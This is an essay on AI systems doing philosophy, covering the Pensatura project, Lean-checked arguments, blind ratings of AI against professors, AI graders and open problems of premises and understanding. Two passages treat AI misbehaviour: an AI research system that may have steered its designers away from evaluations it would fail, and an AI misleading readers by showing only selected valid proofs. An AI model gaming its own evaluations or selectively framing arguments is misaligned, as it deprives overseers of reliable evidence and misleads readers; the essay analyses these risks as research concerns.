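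Lean can't confirm Ben's argument in its current form, because the argument is meant to show only that its conclusion is probable. The prototype also includes what its developers call "machinery for probabilistic assessment". A system that builds on its own earlier conclusions needs such machinery, because small doubts about many premises add up, as in Suppes's theorem.

Clay says Pensatura's first subject is AI research because questions about it are both important and fundable. As evidence of demand, he cites Anthropic's research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and a British funding agency's request for philosophical advice on its AI safety programme. He hopes to expand into policymaking and medicine.

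The system already uses about 2 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. People can read only a tiny fraction of that, so they will depend heavily on the checks the system runs on itself.

### An AI that helped write its own tests

In one of Clay's examples, an AI laboratory has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design the lab's evaluations of it. The weight of a passing result depends on how the evaluations were produced. The lab then needs further arguments about risk, responsibility and delegation to determine what it may do.

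Here is one way to fill in the example, with invented numbers. The lab wants to know whether the system may run experiments for a month without human approval.

| Step | Can Lean check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The system passed the evaluations. | No, the lab has to look at its records. |
| 2. Before the evaluations, there was a 20% chance that the system was unsafe. | No, this is a judgment based on other evidence. |
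| 3. A safe system passes with probability 95%, and an unsafe one with probability u. | No, this depends on how good the evaluations are. |
| 4. So the chance that it is unsafe is now 0.2u / (0.2u + 0.76). | Yes, given the usual rule for learning from evidence. |
| 5. The lab should grant the authority only if this chance is below 5%. | No, this is an ethical premise. |
| 6. So the lab should grant the authority only if u is below 20%. | Yes, this is algebra. |

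If outsiders wrote the evaluations, u might be 10%, which makes the chance that the system is unsafe about 2.6%. If the system steered its designers away from tests it would have failed, u might be 60%, and the chance would be about 14%. The result therefore depends on u, which the lab could estimate by training some systems to be unsafe and counting how many pass, but only if those systems resemble the unsafe systems it is worried about.

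Step 5 covers only when the lab must refuse. Suppose the lab also argues that it may grant the authority because the risk is below 5%. In Pensatura's format, the support claim would be that a risk this small justifies delegation. A critic could object that a person should answer for each decision, however small the risk. To check the argument in Lean, its author would first have to turn the support claim into another premise. Lean would then accept the argument, but the critic would reject the new premise for the same reason.

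The lab might ask Pensatura to estimate u or defend the 5% limit. It would then be relying on one AI to judge how far to rely on another, so it would want to know how good that judgment is.

### Evidence of quality, and doubts about the aim

Clay, judging his own system, says the prototype is more impressive than he ever imagined in 2019, when he first had access to GPT-2, an early language model. He thinks an answer should draw on the best scholarship, confront serious alternatives and challenge the best philosophers working on the question. He is also asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success.

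No independent evaluation of Pensatura seems to have appeared yet. A good one would compare Pensatura's answers with those of the same AI models working without its record of arguments, to show whether the record improves them. It would also report what share of the arguments Lean has checked, and how often experts think the formal version misstates the original argument.

Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, the philosophy news site that published Clay's post, introduced the post with some reservations. He doubts that philosophy is a matter of producing answers, dislikes the drive toward "philosophical efficiency", and worries about what such technology might replace. But he thinks that if Pensatura comes close to working, it will be philosophically important. Clay could reply that labs will make these decisions anyway, and that a reasoned answer in time is better than none. That reply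 works when somebody needs a decision, but it doesn't show that philosophy in general should work this way.

Kaufman had already objected to treating philosophy as a way of accumulating truths. A commenter on his post at Leiter Reports (2026) thought that even if Kaufman is wrong, handing the work to AI may not be worthwhile, because philosophers may gain something from working a problem out themselves, and that may matter more than speed.

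Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) raises a different objection, that a respected colleague's text deserves more credence than an AI's text that a person merely approved afterwards. The colleague chose the words with effort and expertise, which is evidence that they are worth taking seriously. Readers often can't tell whether an argument is sound, so they use the author as a guide, even though soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. In the lab's case, Lean would make the author irrelevant to judging steps 4 and 6, but not the other steps.

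### Strohmaier's case for scale

Pensatura's heavy use of computation fits a prediction by David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research. The field would then become capital-intensive, because better results would require more spending on computation.

He concedes to sceptics that AI prose is often atrocious, that the models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that there is no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem. But his argument doesn't require better models. Philosophical questions are interdependent across the whole subject, so an answer in metaphysics may depend on a point about language, knowledge or physics. AI agents can find relevant claims in distant debates, formalize published theories in bulk and search for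 counterexamples. This takes only modest inventiveness, which AI has already shown by finding a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

Strohmaier thinks the most promising areas are those where verification is possible, such as decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics. The argument is convincing for these areas. LEO-II found the contradiction in Gödel's premises by trying possibilities that people hadn't thought of, and a larger search over more theories would probably find more contradictions. But a counterexample refutes only the formal version of a theory, and the theory's author can answer that the translation was wrong. Someone has to check the translation of every theory an AI formalizes, so the human work grows with the number of theories, however much computing power is available.

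Strohmaier suggests that, for questions without definite answers, AI could explore thousands of positions and ways of combining recorded judgments to find which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. The results would be useful, but they may depend on how the system combines the judgments, much as the best credence for Sleeping Beauty depends on how we add up her errors.

The system would also have to represent philosophers' disagreements accurately. Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt studied language models as stand-ins for panels of philosophers. According to PulseAugur's *AI models show artificial consensus, collapsing philosophical heterogeneity*, the models agreed with one another in ways that real philosophers don't. If the system relied on such models for objections, it might miss the most important ones.

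### Three years of blind ratings

Most philosophy written by AI doesn't come with a proof, so researchers have also tried having people grade it. In an early survey, *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), 21 professional philosophers said in interviews that the models of the time were poor partners for critical thinking because they were too neutral and too servile.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, combined interviews with blind ratings. They recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in 2023 and returned to them in each of the next two years. Every year the participants proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, chosen at random, and a current OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then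 rated the mixed, anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria that they had designed themselves. The average scores were:

| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on every criterion. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0), followed by argumentative rigour (4.4 against 3.9), philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6).

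Over the same period, the participants became more doubtful that AI could really do philosophy. In 2023 many resisted using it at all. By 2024 most treated it as a useful assistant, and in 2025 they argued that it lacked understanding and experience of the world. One participant said that when he attacked the AI's argument about free will, it went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

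Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, considers two explanations. The participants may have moved the goalposts to protect their profession, or, as the researchers suggest, the experience may have made them think harder about what they value in philosophy. He suspects that both are partly right. The ratings and the interviews may also have measured different things. An answer can be clear and well organised even if its author would defend it badly, and nobody in the blind test could reply to what they read.

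The study is weak evidence that AI had overtaken professors. It collected at most eleven answers from professors each year. Because the model answered every question and each professor only one, the two averages may cover questions of different difficulty. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, so the professors had little reason to do their best work. At the start, nine of the 16 raters were students and only four were professors. The preprint's text implies that 12 raters remained in 2025, but its table of participants lists 14. The preprint also says the statistical analysis is still under way, so a difference as small as the one for originality may be due to chance.

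The rise from 2.85 to 4.35 is harder to dismiss, since it is large and the professors' scores changed much less. It also fits the general progress of the models, the best of which are now well ahead of GPT-4.5. But a high score for rigour means only that an argument looked rigorous to the raters, since nobody had checked whether its conclusion followed.

### Letting AI do the grading

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI graders. *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), by Takeshita and Matsuda, describes a system that takes a philosophy paper and writes a commentary on it, from analysis to finished text. Language models rated the arguments in the commentaries as reasonably consistent and well organised.

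It's unclear how reliable such grades are. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared five models with human markers. On structured physics questions, the models ranked students' answers much as people did, with a correlation above 0.6. On 275 essays, agreement about the ranking was close to zero. Giving the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but didn't improve agreement about the ranking.

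The human markers may also have been unreliable, so we can't attribute all the disagreement to the models. But philosophy papers are more like essays than structured questions, and philosophers may disagree about them even more than physicists do about essays. A high grade from an AI therefore can't establish that a paper is good until someone shows that the AI ranks papers as competent readers do.

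### A competition with human judges

Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, are trying a more public test. Their *AI Philosophy Competition*, funded by Forethought, let each entrant submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran. The best essays will win prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

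The winning essays should show what AI can do at its best, and other philosophers will be able to dispute the judges' verdicts. The essays will be weaker evidence of what an AI usually produces, because entrants can generate hundreds and submit the best three. The entries won't include human essays for comparison, and the judges will know they are reading AI work.

How much people contributed to an entry will also matter. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) describes a message from an AI agent called Clips, which had an essay of about 2,300 words but no human to submit it. The rules allow autonomous agents to enter, but every entry needs a human custodian who gives a real name and email address. Clips said it had written the essay in one session with no premises from a human. Weinberg wondered whether someone was playing a joke on him. The judges will also find it hard to verify entrants'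 accounts of their methods, because an essay doesn't show who thought of its best idea.

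## What a proof cannot supply: definitions, premises and understanding

If one of the competition essays comes with a proof that Lean accepts, the judges know that the conclusion follows from the premises, whoever thought of the argument. They may still disagree about whether the conclusion is true. Philosophers have had valid arguments for centuries without agreeing. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of professional philosophers. On 23 of its thirty questions, the leading view had less than 60% support. On Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

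Mathematicians have settled more of their major problems than philosophers have. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven. Since that count, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was also on Hilbert's list. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement.

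### Running an argument backwards

The argument about Ann had two premises, that lying is wrong and that her answer was a lie. Suppose Ben is sure that her answer wasn't wrong, because it saved a life. He can keep the premise about lying and conclude that she didn't lie:

```lean
theorem anns_answer_was_not_a_lie
    (Act : Type) (Lie Wrong : Act → Prop) (a : Act)
    (h1 : ∀ x : Act, Lie x → Wrong x)
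    (h3 : ¬ Wrong a) :
    ¬ Lie a :=
  fun h2 => h3 (h1 a h2)
```

The last line contains the whole original proof, `h1 a h2`. If the answer was a lie, that proof shows it was wrong, which contradicts `h3`. Ben could instead keep the premise that Ann lied and conclude that lying isn't always wrong. The kernel accepts all three arguments. Anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument can reverse it like this, by keeping all the premises but one and deriving that the remaining premise is false.

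An impossibility theorem can support several arguments. Arrhenius's second theorem shows that transitivity and four conditions cannot all hold, so someone who is sure of any four of these five claims can use it to reject the fifth.

Reversing an argument still means giving up some confidence in its premises, and probability theory can partly measure how much. Suppose Ben began with credence 0.9 in each of the two premises about Ann, which commits him to at least 0.8 in the conclusion. On reflection he gives the conclusion only 0.3. His credences in the premises can then add up to at most 1.3, so he has to lower their original total of 1.8 by at least 0.5. He could end up with 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.65 for each. The axioms don't determine which of these he should choose.

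### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually decide what to give up by looking for a reflective equilibrium, a state in which their general principles fit their judgments about particular cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they repeat this until no conflicts remain. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea to justify the rules of inductive reasoning, and John Rawls made it popular in ethics. Carlsmith adds that judgments about cases get substantial but limited weight, and that a principle's simplicity can count in its favour.

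Suppose a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Three claims can't all be true: every lie is wrong, sending him the wrong way is a lie, and sending him the wrong way isn't wrong. Kant rejected the third claim, and most people would reject the first. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the second. He held that a false statement is strictly a lie only if it violates a right of the person who hears it, and a murderer has no right to this information.

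A proof assistant can confirm that the three claims conflict, and a program like Nitpick can find a model of each revised set. Neither gives us a reason to prefer Kant's revision to Grotius's. If we gave each claim a number for how secure it is and had a program drop the least secure one, whoever chose the numbers would determine which claim was dropped. People also change their minds about how secure a claim is as they work through its consequences. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can still end up endorsing different ways of fitting everything together.

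### Definitions that replace premises

Grotius could keep the rule against lying because he changed what counts as a lie. Definitions can do the same kind of work in a formal proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, give a good example, an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Lowe defined God as a necessary concrete being, and argued roughly as follows:

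1. Some abstract things, such as numbers, exist necessarily.
2. All abstract things are dependent, and every dependent thing depends for its existence on something independent.
3. So numbers depend on something that isn't abstract, and is therefore concrete.
4. Nothing contingent (existing at some possible worlds but not others) can explain why a necessary thing exists.
5. So there is a necessary concrete being.

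Lowe's full version has eight premises, some of which connect dependence with explanation. In one reconstruction, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller replaced several of these with part of a definition that Lowe had mentioned but hadn't meant to use. Under that definition, if x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does. The argument is then very short: a number exists at every possible world, and it can't exist without the concrete thing it depends on, so the concrete thing exists at every world too.

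This version doesn't need step 4 as a premise. If "y explains x" just means that x depends on y, step 4 follows from the definition. A critic who wants to deny step 4 now has to argue about what "depends" means. Lean's record of the axioms behind a proof wouldn't reveal the change, because it doesn't include definitions. So a short list of axioms doesn't show that an argument assumes little.

In another reconstruction, "necessary" is an undefined label and "contingent" means "not necessary". The proof then works in ordinary predicate logic, without possible worlds, although Lowe presented his argument as modal. It would also work if "necessary" stood for any other property, such as being round.

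### Trying rival definitions

One reply is that a computer lets people try many definitions quickly and see what each one requires. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. They formalize an argument and use a prover to check whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, a model finder may produce a counterexample, which suggests a missing premise or a better definition, and they try again. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) describes another tool, called a hammer, that searches for a minimal set of premises from which the conclusion follows. Even a simple argument can take hundreds of trials, which might take weeks or months on paper, but with a prover each one often takes seconds.

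The first formal version of Lowe's argument was invalid, and the prover found a proof after Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added three assumptions that Lowe hadn't stated. In one counterexample, something was abstract at one world and concrete at another, so they added the premise that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract. Another contained concrete things that didn't exist, so they added the premise that whatever is concrete exists. They also assumed that accessibility between worlds runs both ways.

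These additions are far too strong, because they make every concrete thing God by Lowe's definition. A pebble, for example, is concrete at our world. If it were abstract at some accessible world, it would be necessarily abstract there, and since accessibility runs both ways, it would be abstract here as well. So it is concrete at every accessible world, and therefore exists at all of them. The prover's proof doesn't use step 4, because the same reasoning works for any concrete thing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had checked that the premises don't make everything exist necessarily, but this check didn't reveal the problem, because abstract things could still fail to exist.

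Their later versions don't have this consequence. The episode supports both sides of the debate. The prover accepted a bad repair, but the repair was stated in three short premises, so a reader can find the fault by hand.

Comparing the versions also shows that every one that works uses the premise that abstract things are dependent. Someone who believes that numbers exist and depend on nothing can therefore reject them all without taking a position on possible worlds or explanation. The best case for formalizing a philosophical argument is that it can narrow the disagreement to a premise both sides can identify, even though it doesn't end the disagreement.

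The method is biased towards finding premises that make an argument valid, including ones the author would never have accepted, because it assumes that the author's conclusion follows and discards formal versions in which it doesn't. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that choosing the sentences and finding new premises still takes human judgment. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), they also concede that no mechanical test can compare a formal theory with a concept that nobody has spelled out, and that the concept may change while people work on it.

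The philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda offer two tests for a formal version of a sentence. It shouldn't make any argument valid that seems incorrect, and it should make valid as many as possible of those that seem correct. For "lying is wrong", the first test favours the version with exceptions, and the second favours the version without them, because it keeps Ann's argument valid. A program could check thousands of such arguments for validity under each version, but a person has to decide which ones seem correct.

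### Choosing which proofs to show

Reversible arguments give an AI an easy way to mislead people. If it wants readers to accept the repugnant conclusion, it can present transitivity and three of Arrhenius's conditions as premises and prove that the fourth, Quality, is false. If it wants them to care less about equality, it can assume Quality and prove that Inequality Aversion is false. Each premise is attractive and each step is valid. The reader is misled only because the AI leaves out the other arguments that the same theorem supports, and Lean cannot detect that omission.

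Carl Shulman described a similar problem with journalism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A newspaper can stir up hatred of a group by reporting one incident after another, even if every report is true and the group behaves no worse than anyone else. Shulman suggested asking whether an article leads its readers to false beliefs on questions with known answers, such as what official statistics show. An AI trained to predict this effect could check huge numbers of articles.

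We could test the facts that philosophical writing by AI relies on in the same way, but nobody has an answer key for whether Quality is true. A weaker test would give one group of readers the argument against Quality and another group the argument against Inequality Aversion. If each group was convinced by the argument it read, we would know that readers' conclusions depended on which argument was selected for them. It would also help to ask the AI for the complete set of conflicting claims instead of an argument against one of them, and to ask a different AI for the best case on the other side. The second AI is less useful if it has the same bias as the first.

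### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

Some mathematicians and philosophers think a proof that nobody understands is missing something even when its premises aren't in dispute. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. A proof is special because a reader can, in principle, go through it alone and so have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of Lean that no human had read through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

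"Empty" is too strong, because we now know that the hypothesis is true and mathematicians can rely on it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that people want more from a proof than truth. Published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but readers still learn from them why a theorem holds. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) likewise argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge.

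The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he doesn't count a claim as knowledge until he has convinced himself of it. One of his examples, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. If you try to picture a third point, you will soon convince yourself that there can't be one. Someone who only had a certificate from Lean would believe the claim without seeing why it is true.

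Friedman is right that we rely on the kernel, but this differs from relying on an expert because anyone can rerun the check with another kernel. Friedman draws on Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Lean can do the skeptic's job of checking the steps of a proof, but a human skeptic can also ask why the author chose these premises.

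AI may get better at explaining what it proves. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from the foundations where mathematicians would cite known ones. This may make the proofs less intuitive, but readers who expect it can allow for it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay prompted by the Navier-Stokes result, asks mathematicians not to accept a proof until somebody has explained it. M. Levent Doğan, on the other side of the debate, wondered why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it does not assume AI will remain unable to do so, and only asks people to wait for an explanation.

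A journal can reasonably wait, but waiting can harm someone who has to act. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and to apply to the case at hand, but only has to understand its statement. The AI laboratory that had to decide how much authority to give its research system could likewise accept the algebra without working through it.

It couldn't accept the 5% risk limit on trust in the same way, and here understanding has a practical use. The proof of Arrhenius's theorem is short enough for a reader to see how much the best-off people lose under Inequality Aversion, and to decide whether that is too much to ask. A proof of 100,000 lines would establish that the conditions conflict, but it might not help anyone decide which to doubt. Similarly, once people understood LEO-II's refutation of Gödel's premises, they could see why Scott's extra clause matters.

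### Judging premises without a proof

People will still want help with premises, and several writers have proposed ways to get it from AI. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy, extending our concepts to new cases in ways we would endorse on reflection. Suppose an AI has to decide whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our present moral practice to this case, but we might still care that the AI extends it as we would. Carlsmith expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could work out how people would extend their ethics. He thinks making sure the AI reasons this way when it acts will be harder.

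He suggests training AI more on good examples of people applying a concept or principle to a new case than on academic papers. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting and then study the results.

The main objection is that people do philosophy in different ways. In the survey Chalmers reports, 26% of philosophers favoured deontology (an ethics of duties), 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, and more reflection might not lead them to agree. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and doesn't try to answer either. That is a sensible way to divide up the research, but whoever trains the system will have to choose. They will also get little feedback on their choice. We can grade a forecast when the date arrives, but in ethics we can only observe that opinions have changed,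 which doesn't show that they improved.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a safeguard to the plan in which each generation of AIs grades the next. Developers could run the process with several different models and trust the answers the models converge on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

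However, good reasoning may not lead to one answer. As Bentham's Bulldog admits, the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. In that case the process could produce ever more skilful defenders of both views. Convergence would be some evidence of truth if the models were independent, but they may agree because they learned from much the same text. Small errors could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of picking better philosophers and not merely more persuasive ones, the chance that ten generations would all do so would be about 60%.

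Shulman proposes trusting whatever rules of reasoning do best on checkable questions, and he gives an example from science. In prestigious journals, perhaps half of studies replicate. Under Registered Reports, journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the results, and Shulman says these studies replicate about as often as they should. This one rule made a large, measurable difference to how often studies replicate.

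With AI, researchers could test thousands of such rules. They could give a system only the evidence available in 1900 and see whether the rules lead it toward quantum mechanics, provided its training hadn't revealed the answer. They could also train an AI to deceive its readers while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the AI could no longer do so. Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, because a large enough set could contain whatever answers its authors wanted.

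This plan should help a lot with disputes that are partly about facts. Shulman points out that people who defended the divine right of kings, or kept women out of professions, relied on claims that careful reasoning could have discredited. The plan has difficulty with disputes that remain when the facts are settled. An AI that answers 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem and one that answers 1/2 can make the same predictions about every coin toss and every awakening, so they would have identical records. Two AIs that differ only in their moral views can also have identical records.
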